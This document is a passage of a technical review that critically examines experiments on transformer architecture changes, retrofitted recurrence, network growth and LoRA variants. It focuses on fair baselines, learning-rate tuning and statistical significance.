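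Starting new blocks as the identity may not be best. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports better results from starting each new block with the average of its two neighbours' weights. That design also adds blocks only in the first half of the network and deletes some at the end, so comparing the two complete models can't isolate the effect of the starting values.

### Adding loops to a trained language model

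Recent work adds computation to trained language models by repeating some of their layers. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) removed six of the 22 layers in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and looped the middle eight of the remaining 16. Their control was the original model trained further on the same data in the same order. After training on mathematical text, the looped models scored higher on grade-school mathematics even at equal training FLOPs, so extra training doesn't explain their lead.

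On other tasks, the winner depended on how much repair the altered model received first. McLeish and colleagues tried training on a mixture of general and mathematical text, both directly and after a "healing" phase of 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text:

| Model and training | ARC-Easy (school science) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, no healing | 52.7% | 52.0% |
| Original, no healing | 61.2% | 46.2% |
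| Looped, with healing | 65.2% | 51.2% |
| Original, with healing | 62.5% | 45.2% |

Healing raised the looped model's ARC-Easy score by 12.5 points and the original's by only 1.3, so the looped model went from clearly behind to slightly ahead. Giving both models equal training was therefore not quite a fair test, because only the looped model had damage to repair. The looped model also used more computation, since with 32 loops each token passed through 264 layers, compared with 22 in the original.

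McLeish and colleagues also trained a looped model from random parameters, this time using Llama-3.2-1B as the original model. After 120 billion tokens, it was still well behind the version that began with trained layers, and they estimated that it would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up. At ordinary training budgets, then, a looped model that begins with trained layers gets most of its ability from them.

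Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, compared two ways of training the same loop. Both started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, modified so that its middle 12 layers could be repeated. Before further training, the modified model behaved exactly like the original when it ran those layers once. One version kept every original parameter frozen and trained 6 million new ones, including small corrections to the looped layers (LoRA). The other trained 180.6 million parameters, including all those in the looped layers.

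The task was to follow a chain of instructions such as "Ben passes to Max, Max passes to Eve" for a given number of steps. Both versions trained on chains of up to eight steps for the same number of training steps, and Shapiro tested them on chains of up to 14:

| Version | 1–10 steps | 11–14 steps | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original parameters frozen | 98.0% | 48.2% | 83.8% |
| Looped layers fully trained | 96.4% | 53.1% | 84.0% |

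The overall scores are almost equal, but the ranking reverses between 11 and 12 steps. The exact point where it reverses may depend on the random seed. In a related experiment with full training, the chain length the model could handle after a fixed amount of training ranged from 7.0 to 9.0 across three seeds.

Shapiro also fine-tuned the ordinary Qwen model. It solved 27.7% of the problems when it answered directly and 72.1% when it wrote out its steps. Doubling the run from 2,000 to 4,000 training steps added only one correct answer out of 1,792 in each case, so a short training run probably doesn't explain its lower scores. But the looped models also received feedback on intermediate steps, and Shapiro describes the experiment as a comparison of whole systems that can't isolate the effect of the architecture.

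Similar conversions now exist for models that process both images and text. *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026) points out that every loop stores its own intermediate results for each token. A looped model can therefore need more memory for these results than the original, even if it has fewer parameters.

### Growing a network within a parameter budget

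Some methods alternate many times between adding to the network and training it. *CAGE-NAS* (Florido Gomez and Rivaud, 2026) trained a network to predict the output of a fixed mathematical formula. The network started with three hidden layers of two neurons each and gained more neurons whenever training could no longer reliably reduce its training error. Each addition initially left the predictions unchanged. Growth stopped at around 600 parameters.

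As a control of similar size, Florido Gomez and Rivaud searched for the best ordinary network with at most 600 parameters. Across four seeds, they trained 76,646 candidates once each, tuned the most promising ones with 60 settings, and chose a winner by its validation error. They also retrained each grown network's final layout from scratch, again with 60 settings. The table gives test errors, so lower is better:

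| Seed | Grown network | Best ordinary network found | Grown layout retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0642 | 0.0538 | 0.0705 |
| 1 | 0.0680 | 0.0674 | 0.0626 |
| 2 | 0.0585 | 0.0589 | 0.0749 |
| 3 | 0.0544 | 0.0641 | 0.0721 |
| Mean | 0.0613 | 0.0611 | 0.0700 |

The grown and ordinary networks each did better on two seeds, and their averages are practically equal. The paper emphasizes that every grown network ranked above 99.8% of the alternatives, but most of those alternatives had trained only once, with one shared setting. The tuned search is the fairer control, and it gives no sign that growing a network makes it more accurate than a well-chosen ordinary one. Growth may still find a good layout with less work, though Florido Gomez and Rivaud have not yet measured its running time.

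Retraining the same layouts from scratch gave an average error 0.0087 higher, but this difference is only 1.6 times its standard error. With four pairs of runs, it would need to be 3.18 times to be significant at the 5% level, so the result is only weak evidence that gradual growth leads to better parameters.

### A new head on DistilBERT

*Attention Is Not What You Need* (Zhang, 2025) compared two heads on DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. The task, SNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One head was a two-layer transformer. The other, a Grassmann–Plücker head, replaces attention with a geometric calculation. It shortens the list of numbers for each token, then computes uᵢvⱼ − uⱼvᵢ for every pair of positions i and j in two tokens' shortened lists, u and v. These values describe the plane that contains both lists.

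The Grassmann–Plücker head scored 0.8538 on the test set and the transformer head 0.8511. The difference of 0.0027 corresponds to about 26 of the roughly 9,800 sentence pairs. At an accuracy of 0.85, the standard error of one score is √(0.85 × 0.15/9,800), or 0.0036, which is larger than the gap. If the two heads had used separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would be 0.0051, almost twice the gap.

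A paired test would be more sensitive, but the gap between the heads would probably still not be significant. It would reach significance only if one head was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 180 questions, or 1.9% of the total. If this happened on 5.2% of questions, as it did for two runs of a single model on BoolQ in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the gap would be only about 1.2 standard errors.

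It also isn't clear which parameters were trained. Zhang calls DistilBERT a fixed feature extractor, but also writes that both heads trained "from the same initialization of the backbone", which could mean that DistilBERT's parameters changed too. Zhang says only that the heads have comparable parameter counts, and reports one accuracy for each head without error bars or the number of seeds, so the result is compatible with a small advantage for either head. Running several seeds of each head, with DistilBERT frozen in one set of runs and fully trained in another, would make the comparison much more informative.

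Even a reliable lead would not show that a language model can work without attention, because DistilBERT's attention layers combine information from different tokens before either head receives it. Zhang tested that claim more directly by training whole language models from scratch, with the geometric calculation replacing attention in every layer. These models had 3% to 5% more parameters than the ordinary transformers, and their perplexity was about 11% worse in all three comparisons.

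## Many modifications under one shared training recipe

Most of the experiments so far compared one new design with one baseline, and the design's inventors often ran them. Researchers can instead implement many published changes in one codebase and train each with the same data, settings and amount of computation. No change then benefits from months of tuning by its inventors. The results also include the changes that failed, which separate papers seldom report. But if the shared baseline is badly trained or gets an unlucky random seed, every comparison is distorted.

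### More than 40 changes in 2021

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, set the pattern for such studies. Their baseline was a 223-million-parameter transformer trained on about 34 billion tokens of web text. They fine-tuned each model on language understanding (the SuperGLUE tests), summarization and question answering, and separately trained each design to translate English into German. Where they could, they kept either the parameter count or the FLOPs close to the baseline's. To measure noise, they trained each design five times for an eighth of the full schedule. The baseline's loss at that point was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

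In the main results, 15 of 51 variants finished the full schedule with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838. Only seven of the 15 matched the baseline in both parameters and FLOPs. Five of these used gated feed-forward layers, which multiply the results of two linear calculations. The best of them, SwiGLU, reached 1.789. The other two were a simpler form of normalization called RMS norm (1.821) and a thinner network with 18 layers instead of 12 (1.831). The remaining eight all had more parameters than the baseline. The Switch Transformer had the lowest loss, 1.758, but stored 1.1 billion parameters.

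Narang and colleagues noticed that the changes that helped were mostly minor, expensive, or invented in the codebase they were using. They considered five explanations for the failure of the rest:

- Their codebase might be unusual. They thought this unlikely, because one of the transformer's inventors had written it and it had produced leading results.
- Their tasks might be unsuitable, but these covered most uses of transformers at the time.
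- They might have programmed the changes incorrectly. They wrote to the inventors of 12 changes, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was right.
- The changes might have needed their own settings. They argued that a truly useful change should work with a reasonable range of settings, and that a few should have been lucky with the shared ones.
- Improvements might often fail to carry over to other implementations and tasks, which is the explanation they favoured.

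Narang and colleagues' case against the tuning explanation is their weakest. They tested it on only one design, the Universal Transformer, with 25 configurations. Only two improved on its starting loss of 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, still well short of the baseline's 2.182. This is little evidence about the other designs. Settings evidently mattered for some changes, because ReZero and Fixup did so badly with the shared training algorithm that they were given a different one. Both still did worse than the baseline.

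### Nineteen newer changes

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer changes and larger models. Their baseline has 1.2 billion parameters and already includes SwiGLU and RMS norm, two of the successes from 2021. They trained every model on 23 billion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and the same schedule. FLOPs differed from the baseline's by at most 0.13%. (The stated batch size and number of steps would give 46 billion tokens, so one of these figures is wrong or the models saw the data twice.)

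The main score is the average accuracy on 12 tests, including BoolQ, LAMBADA and MMLU. Averaging removes a lot of noise. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on a different kind of processor, its scores on individual tests changed by up to 2.9 points, but the average only went from 48.20% to 48.21%. This close agreement was partly luck, because the average varied by more than 0.01 points between seeds.

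To follow the results, it helps to know how attention works. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with another token's key to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores x₁ to xₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

The layer outputs a weighted average of the values. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before they are compared, so the scores can't become extreme. Softpick changes softmax so that many tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

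HybridNorm changes where the network normalizes, or rescales, the numbers that pass through it. In the formulas below, x is the input to a block's attention or feed-forward part, and F computes the correction that part adds to x. Most current models use Pre-Norm, x + F(Norm(x)), which leaves the direct path for x untouched. The original transformer used Post-Norm, Norm(x + F(x)), which rescales that path too. HybridNorm combines the two within each block.

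The paper's count of 20 modifications includes the baseline, so there are 19 changes. The table gives each change's difference from the baseline in percentage points. The z column is the difference at 1.2 billion parameters divided by the baseline's standard deviation across three seeds, which is 0.208 points.

| Change | What it does | Difference at 1.2 billion | z | Difference at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
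| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | 4.47 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Mixes Pre-Norm and Post-Norm | +0.67 | 3.19 | Diverged |
| QK-Norm | Rescales queries and keys | +0.53 | 2.51 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each part | +0.51 | 2.45 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | Uses a simpler feed-forward function, squared | +0.49 | 2.36 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Suppresses distracting tokens | +0.45 | 2.15 | +1.07 |
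| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines QK-Norm with another feed-forward gate | +0.34 | 1.60 | +1.69 |
| Gated attention + QK-Norm | Adds a gate to attention's output | +0.26 | 1.23 | Not run |
| Softmax-Cap | Limits extreme scores | +0.25 | 1.18 | Not run |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.23 | 1.11 | +1.18 |
| Value-Residual | Reuses the first layer's values | +0.17 | 0.81 | Not run |
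| GeGLU | Uses another feed-forward gate | +0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |
| DenseFormer | Averages the outputs of all earlier layers | −0.20 | −0.97 | Not run |
| Differential attention | Subtracts one set of weights from another | −0.50 | −2.45 | Not run |
| LayerScale | Makes each part's contribution start near zero | −0.91 | −4.42 | Not run |
| Hyper-connections | Adds a second path around the layers | −2.03 | −9.79 | Diverged |
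| Attention residuals | Chooses a mixture of earlier layers' outputs | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Scales scores by the logarithm of text length | −6.21 | −29.9 | Diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | Weights each token independently | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

Zhao and colleagues count a change as nominally different from the baseline if z is above 2 or below −2. By that rule, six changes helped, six hurt and seven were within the noise. After a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests, only Softpick and HybridNorm still counted as improvements.

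### The published designs and the tested versions

Putting many designs into one codebase requires reimplementing each one, and several of these reimplementations differ from the published versions. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) subtracts 1 from each e^x, replaces negative results with zero, and divides by the sum of the absolute values of e^x − 1. Zhao and colleagues instead computed ordinary softmax weights, subtracted 1/n from each, and replaced negative results with zero.

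Their sigmoid attention differs too. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, subtract log n from each score and apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives a number between 0 and 1. The Tencent version starts with nothing subtracted and divides the sigmoid's result by n. For four tokens, these formulas give quite different weights:

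| Score | Softmax | Softpick, published | Softpick, tested | Sigmoid, published | Sigmoid, tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The two versions of Softpick use different formulas, which may explain their conflicting results. Zuhri and colleagues found that their version matched softmax at 340 million parameters but did worse at 1.8 billion, where its training loss was 0.12 higher and its LAMBADA accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 49.4% for softmax. The Tencent version beat softmax at both 1.2 and 3 billion parameters.

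*HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) normalizes the queries, keys and values inside attention and uses Post-Norm in the feed-forward part. The Tencent version has ordinary Pre-Norm attention, an arrangement Zhuo and colleagues had tried and called Pre-Post. In their 550-million-parameter models, Pre-Post lowered perplexity on web text from 20.30 to 20.15, half the improvement of the full design, which reached 20.00.

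The Tencent versions of hyper-connections and Selective Attention are also simplified. Zhao and colleagues describe each version in an appendix, but the names in their results table don't reliably indicate what they tested.

### How much three baseline seeds can support

The reported p-values are calculated as if the baseline's standard deviation were known exactly, but it is estimated from three runs, and the true value could be several times larger. Calculated this way, Softpick's z of 4.47 gives a p-value of 0.000008, or 0.00015 after correction for 19 tests. HybridNorm's corrected p-value is 0.027.

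A fairer calculation makes two adjustments. The baseline's average is itself uncertain, so the standard deviation of the difference between a single new run and that average is σ√(1 + 1/3). Dividing z by √(4/3) accounts for this and gives t = 3.87 for Softpick. The calculation should also use a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which the two-sided p-value has a simple formula:

p = 1 − t/√(t² + 2)

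Softpick's single run then has a p-value of 0.06 and HybridNorm's has 0.11, both before correction. To remain significant after correcting for 19 tests, a result would need a z above 22 or below −22. Only sigmoid attention, SSMax and attention residuals meet that threshold, and all three made results worse.

By the same formula, a change with no effect has a 23% chance of a z beyond 2 in either direction, so about four of 19 useless changes would cross that threshold on average. Softmax-Cap happens to provide a check because it was nearly a repeat of the baseline. Zhao and colleagues note that its limit almost never applied to texts of this length, yet it scored 0.25 points higher than the baseline.

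Three seeds give stronger evidence for Softpick than its first run alone. Softpick scored 49.22%, 49.05% and 49.31%, while the baseline scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.0053, which becomes 0.10 after correction for 19 tests. Zhao and colleagues say that this test needs no correction because it concerns one method. However, they gave Softpick extra seeds because it was the strongest change of its kind, so its first run may have been lucky.

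Leaving out that first run avoids the problem. The two later runs average 49.18%, almost the same as the first. An ordinary t-test of these two against the baseline gives p = 0.016, with no need to correct for the whole set of 19. Combining the noise estimates from the baseline, Softpick and QK-Norm, which each had three seeds, gives Softpick a corrected p-value of about 0.01, assuming all three designs vary equally. The Tencent version of Softpick therefore probably improves accuracy by about 0.9 points with this recipe. The evidence for HybridNorm is much weaker because it had only one run.

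The paper contradicts itself about whether the seeds also changed the order of the data. This probably matters little, since Kim and colleagues found that changing the initial parameters alone produced nearly all the variation in loss.

### The check at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues also trained 12 of the changes in a 3-billion-parameter model. The seven promising changes that finished training all beat the baseline, by 0.93 to 1.69 points, but they shared a single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all seven gains are too large. Judging by the noise at 1.2 billion parameters, its score would have to be about 4.5 standard deviations too low to account for even the smallest gain, so there is probably some real benefit.

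The size of the benefit is less certain. The average gain from these seven changes rose from 0.50 points in the smaller model to 1.17 in the larger one. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and the top three designs all included QK-Norm. One possible reason is the learning rate, which stayed at 0.0003 for the larger model. Zuhri and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.0003 to 0.0002 when they scaled from 340 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Ramapuram and colleagues found that QK-Norm makes language models less sensitive to the learning rate. If 0.0003 was too high for the 3-billion-parameter baseline, tuning the baseline's learning rate would shrink QK-Norm's lead.

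HybridNorm diverged, meaning its calculations broke down and training could not continue. This happened with all three seeds, after 2,800 to 3,500 steps, so bad luck is an unlikely cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the known instability of Post-Norm in deep networks. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) explain how depth causes this instability. Training sends a signal backwards from the loss through every layer to work out how each weight should change. If x and the correction F(x) are of similar size, each Post-Norm step divides this signal by about √2, so only about 1/2^(L/2) of it remains after L of these steps.

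The Tencent model grew from 24 to 28 blocks, each with one Post-Norm step. By this estimate, the signal reaching the first layers became only four times weaker. The network also became 50% wider, again with no change in the learning rate, which may have contributed to the divergence. Zhuo and colleagues trained the full HybridNorm design without trouble at 29 layers, where pure Post-Norm failed, although that model had only 543 million parameters. The divergence shows that one variant fails with this recipe, not that HybridNorm in general fails at 3 billion parameters.

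### Similar loss, very different accuracy

Zhao and colleagues judge designs by accuracy because they found that loss can be a poor guide to it:

| Model at 1.2 billion parameters | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 48.8% |
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2% |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 32.2% |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1% |
| Attention residuals | 2.817 | 42.2% |

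Sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4%, according to the paper, but lowered accuracy by 16 points. The 0.058 gap in loss was about seven times the standard deviation between seeds that Kim and colleagues measured, which was enough to indicate a problem. But it did not indicate how severe the problem was, and ranking the three failed designs by loss gives the reverse of their ranking by accuracy.

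According to the paper, sigmoid attention did badly because it can't concentrate on a single token, which LAMBADA requires. The paper reports that LAMBADA accuracy fell from 42% to nearly zero and that the other 11 tests lost 3 to 8 points each. Those figures give an average drop of at most 10.8 points, not the reported 16.1. For SSMax, it reports losses of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every test and no large drop on any, but an average drop of 6.2. Either the averages or the descriptions of individual test results must be wrong. If the average for sigmoid attention is right, the model did little better than guessing, which would score roughly 31% on these mostly multiple-choice tests.

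Text length could be the cause. The formulas for both designs include n, the number of tokens. All the training and validation texts had 1,024 tokens, but many test questions are far shorter. If the program used each text's actual length, a question of 128 tokens would get sigmoid weights eight times as large as those for the same words at the start of a training text. The validation loss would look normal while the test scores collapsed. Measuring the loss on short texts would show whether this happened.

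The result is weak evidence about sigmoid attention as published. Ramapuram and colleagues had already reported that dividing by n is not enough without a suitable starting offset and LayerScale. With 1 billion parameters and 2,048-token texts, their version averaged 49.5% on a set of language tests, compared with 49.4% for softmax. With 4,096-token texts, it scored a point lower than softmax until they added another normalization step. At 7 billion parameters, with that step in both models, sigmoid attention scored 59.6% and softmax 59.0%.

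Other results besides this doubtful case also show a gap between loss and accuracy. In the 2021 study, the rank correlation between perplexity and task scores was 0.87 for SuperGLUE but only 0.69 for question answering. A design called transparent attention had a loss only 2% higher than the baseline's, yet scored 54.3 on SuperGLUE compared with the baseline's 71.7. It fell just as far behind when Narang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different way of representing word order. Transparent attention mainly adds connections between layers, whereas Zhao and colleagues suggest that the problem is concentrated in changes to attention's output.

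Training settings can have a similar effect. The models in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. Models with lower loss usually reasoned better after fine-tuning, but in some groups a model with lower loss did worse. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), however, found that a single curve predicted test performance from validation loss across model sizes and ways of stretching limited data. It compared data strategies and scales, not new attention formulas, so it doesn't show that loss is a safe basis for choosing between architectures.

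### One learning rate for every design

The main objection to the Tencent study is that it did not tune the learning rate for each design. Its shared settings are typical for Pre-Norm transformers, so they favour the baseline, which is one, and designs that resemble it. A different shared rate could favour other designs. Chen and Wei built a Post-Norm transformer called KEEL that works best with a higher learning rate than Pre-Norm models use. At such a rate, KEEL trained smoothly while the Pre-Norm baseline became unstable. The fixed settings may also have hurt LayerScale in the Tencent study. LayerScale starts each part's contribution at a ten-thousandth of its normal size, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may have learned too slowly under those settings to catch up.

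They reply in the limitations section that tuning each method would bring back the difference they wanted to remove. They accept that their claims cover only one recipe, one collection of text and models of 1.2 to 3 billion parameters. They also accept that a design that diverged might be stable with other settings.

The reply is only partly convincing. Tuning the new designs more than the baseline would make the comparison unfair, but trying the same three learning rates on every model, including the baseline, would not. The extra compute is a better reason for not trying them. One run took eight processors about 16 hours, so 20 models needed about 2,600 processor-hours, and three rates for each would have needed about 7,700.

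A shared recipe is the right test for someone who already has a working setup and wants to know whether a change will help without further tuning. It also makes gains more believable than failures, because if the settings suit the baseline, a successful change has improved on it despite less suitable settings. QK-Norm may be an exception, since part of its advantage may come from tolerating a badly chosen learning rate. A change that fails may still work with other settings, a more faithful implementation or a larger model. The papers that introduced hyper-connections and attention residuals report gains at much larger scales.

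## Learning-rate sweeps: giving each method its own setting

A learning-rate sweep for each design would show whether the low scores in the Tencent study came from poor designs or from an unsuitable shared rate. Sweeps take much less compute in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, and some of the most thorough ones were done on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model.

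### Curvature and the best rate

The best learning rate depends on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose a network has one parameter, at a distance x from its best value, and the loss there is λx²/2 above its minimum. The number λ is the curvature. The slope of the loss is λx, so a training step with learning rate η moves the parameter by ηλx and leaves it at a distance of

(1 − ηλ)x

With η = 1/λ, the parameter reaches its best value in one step. A lower rate takes more steps, and a higher rate overshoots. Above 2/λ, each step ends further from the minimum than it began, so the loss grows.

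Two such networks with curvatures of 1 and 10 need different learning rates. A rate of 0.1 takes the second to its minimum in one step, but leaves the first with 35% of its distance to go after ten steps. A rate of 1 takes the first to its minimum in one step, but multiplies the second's distance from its minimum by nine at every step. Testing both networks at either rate would therefore make one look much worse than the other, although each can reach its minimum in a single step at its own best rate.

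A real network has many parameters, and its loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. The Hessian is a table of how the slope for each parameter changes as each parameter moves. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the sharpest direction. The same learning rate applies in every direction, so the sharpest direction limits how large the rate can be, and the best rate tends to fall as λ_max rises.

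The link is only approximate. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, cite earlier work in which modern networks did best at rates between 2/λ_max and 12/λ_max, above the limit for this simple case. Most language-model training also uses AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter.

Two designs can differ in curvature even if they make identical predictions at the start. Suppose a design stores a weight as a product, b × a. If the loss has curvature k with respect to the weight, it has curvature ka² with respect to b. Raising a from 0.1 to 1 therefore increases the curvature with respect to b 100-fold. LoRA stores its changes to the weights as products of this kind.

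### LoRA and its variants

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. In a layer whose pretrained weights form a matrix W with m rows and n columns, it turns the input x into

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Training leaves W frozen and changes only A (r × n) and B (m × r), where the rank r is small. α sets the strength of the correction. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 8 hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the model begins with its pretrained predictions. After training, the correction can be added to W, so the model needs no more computation than the original.

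Many variants change only the starting values. PiSSA uses the singular value decomposition to write W as a sum of simple matrices, then builds A and B from the r largest. It subtracts the product of A and B from the frozen weights so that the initial predictions stay the same. LoRA-GA takes its starting values from the slopes of the loss on a sample of the training data, so that its first step resembles a step of full fine-tuning. DoRA changes the layer itself by learning the length of each column of the weight matrix separately from its direction.

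The papers introducing these methods claimed large gains. According to Lee and colleagues, PiSSA's paper reported an accuracy improvement of about 10% on GSM8K, and DoRA's reported 37.2% on commonsense questions. The paper on LoFT, which adjusts the training algorithm to imitate full fine-tuning, claimed a further 40.0% over DoRA. Most such papers, including these three, did not tune plain LoRA's learning rate.

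### Nine variants against plain LoRA

Lee and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine variants on mathematics, programming, commonsense questions and instruction following. They used four language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and tried four learning rates per factor of ten, over a roughly thousandfold range. They tested all nine variants only on the two smallest models, averaging each result over three runs. On the two larger models, they tested four variants, with a single run for each result.

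On the smallest model, the best mathematics scores of all ten methods fell within 0.84 points of one another. The gaps were 0.52 points in mathematics for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.43 in mathematics and 1.75 in programming for the 7-billion model, and 1.81 in mathematics for the 13-billion model. Rank also made a difference. PiSSA was up to 1.67 points behind plain LoRA at ranks of 32 and below, and 0.33 ahead at rank 256. The largest gap at any rank was 2.15 points.

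The methods needed very different rates to reach these similar peaks. Lee and colleagues measured λ_max at the start of training, and the table gives its value for one layer of the smallest model:

| Method | Starting values of A and B | λ_max | Best rate compared with LoRA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Random and zero | 4.7 | Same |
| Init[AB] | Both random | 8.5 | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | Smallest parts of W | 8.3 | 3.2 times lower |
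| PiSSA | Largest parts of W | 53.8 | 10 times lower |
| LoRA-GA | Slopes of the loss | 264.7 | 18 times lower |
| OLoRA | Another decomposition of W | 297.3 | 18 times lower |

Methods with much higher curvature needed much lower learning rates, as the theory predicts, but not in proportion. LoRA-GA's curvature was 56 times LoRA's, but its best rate was only 18 times lower. On the 1-billion-parameter model, PiSSA's best rate was only two to three times lower than LoRA's. A sweep is therefore still necessary, though measuring curvature can help researchers choose where to start it.

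### Three meanings of fair tuning

A comparison can be fair in three senses: both methods use the same settings, both get the same tuning budget, or each runs at its own best setting. Lee and colleagues' mathematics scores for the 1-billion-parameter model show how much depends on the choice. The table uses their twelve rates at a batch size of 64 and keeps the best score from each set of rates:

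| Meaning of "fair" | Rates tried | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings | 0.00002 | 9.12% | 13.67% | +4.55 |
| Same settings | 0.0011 | 19.83% | 15.53% | −4.30 |
| Same budget | 0.00002, 0.0002, 0.002 | 17.54% | 20.68% | +3.14 |
| Same budget | 0.000063, 0.00063, 0.0063 | 20.46% | 19.11% | −1.35 |
| Each at its best | All twelve | 20.46% | 20.68% | +0.22 |

Comparing methods at the same settings, as with a shared training recipe, only tests what happens when one method is swapped for another without further tuning. Here, using a different shared learning rate changes which method wins.

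Giving each method three tries doesn't solve the problem, because one set of rates happens to include PiSSA's best value and miss LoRA's, while the other includes LoRA's and misses PiSSA's. The comparison is still realistic for someone who can do only three runs and would try the same rates.

To compare methods at their best, researchers extend each sweep until it has a clear peak, even if one method needs more runs than the other. They need this kind of comparison to support a claim that a design can do something the baseline can't.

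PiSSA's final lead of 0.22 points is far smaller than the noise. The standard deviations across three runs were 0.79 points for LoRA and 0.77 for PiSSA, so the standard error of the difference is 0.64. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about −1.6 to +2.0 points. The sweep therefore rules out a ten-point advantage on this task, but either method could still be a point better.

The peak scores are probably slightly inflated by the winner's curse, because the same runs were used to choose each best rate and to score it. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) addressed this bias for one selected pair of models by reporting results from ten new seeds. The bias matters less for Lee and colleagues' comparison, since every method had a similar number of chances to get a high score by luck.

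### A large lead at a very low rate

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) independently reached the same conclusion with more variants. It tested 20, each at the same eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001, by fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters and measuring its accuracy on GSM8K.

At the lowest learning rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and plain LoRA 52.82%, a lead of more than 11 points. At a rate of 0.0001, plain LoRA reached 75.51%. The best result for any variant was 75.59%, from LoRA+, which gives LoRA's matrices A and B separate learning rates. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, that is one more correct answer than plain LoRA. He and colleagues used a single seed, which is too few to rank the leading methods, but noise is unlikely to explain why an 11-point lead disappeared.

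They attribute LoRA-GA's early advantage to its starting values. Plain LoRA starts with B at zero, so the gradient for A is zero and only B can change at first. With a very low learning rate, B grows slowly and the model barely learns. LoRA-GA's initial gradients are about 100 times larger, which helps when the rate is too low or the training too short, but a suitable rate gives plain LoRA the same benefit.

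Batch size can create similar false advantages, because the best learning rate usually rises with batch size. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that PiSSA beat MiLoRA with large batches and lost to it with small ones, a pattern that matched the settings in their original papers. Plain LoRA beat both when each method used its best batch size. In Lee and colleagues' results with the learning rate fixed at 0.0002, LoRA leads PiSSA by 0.9 points with batches of 16 and trails it by 3.7 with batches of 128.

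Some LoRA variants keep an advantage after tuning. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), LoRA-Pro and LoRA-RITE beat tuned LoRA on a set of language-understanding tasks, but LoFT did not, averaging 88.83% against LoRA's 88.93%. Lee and colleagues also point to LoRA-One, whose inventors swept the learning rate thoroughly and still found an improvement of about 2%. These gains are much smaller than those claimed in the papers on PiSSA, DoRA and LoFT.

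### The price of a wrong rate

For models trained from scratch, Wang and colleagues fitted a formula in *ArchSpace* that gives the cost of a wrong learning rate. They trained two language-model designs, based on Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, at many sizes, rates and batch sizes. If the batch size is at its best value and the learning rate is too high or too low by a factor of k, the extra loss is

ΔL = 2h[cosh(ln k) − 1] = h(k + 1/k − 2)

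The number h measures how sensitive the model is to its rate. For the Qwen3.5 design,

h = 17.9 × M^(−0.075) × D^(−0.242)

where M is the number of training FLOPs per token and D is the number of training tokens. Their smallest Qwen3.5 model has 93 million parameters and uses 677 million FLOPs per token. With 2 billion tokens, h is 0.0219, and the formula gives these costs:

| Rate wrong by a factor of | Extra loss |
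|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.177 |

The OLMo3 version of the formula gives similar penalties for a model of about this size, 0.013 when the learning rate is off by a factor of 2 and 0.057 when it is off by a factor of 4. Larger models with more training are less sensitive. For the Qwen3.5 design with 1.2 billion parameters and 12 billion tokens, the penalties are 0.006 and 0.026.

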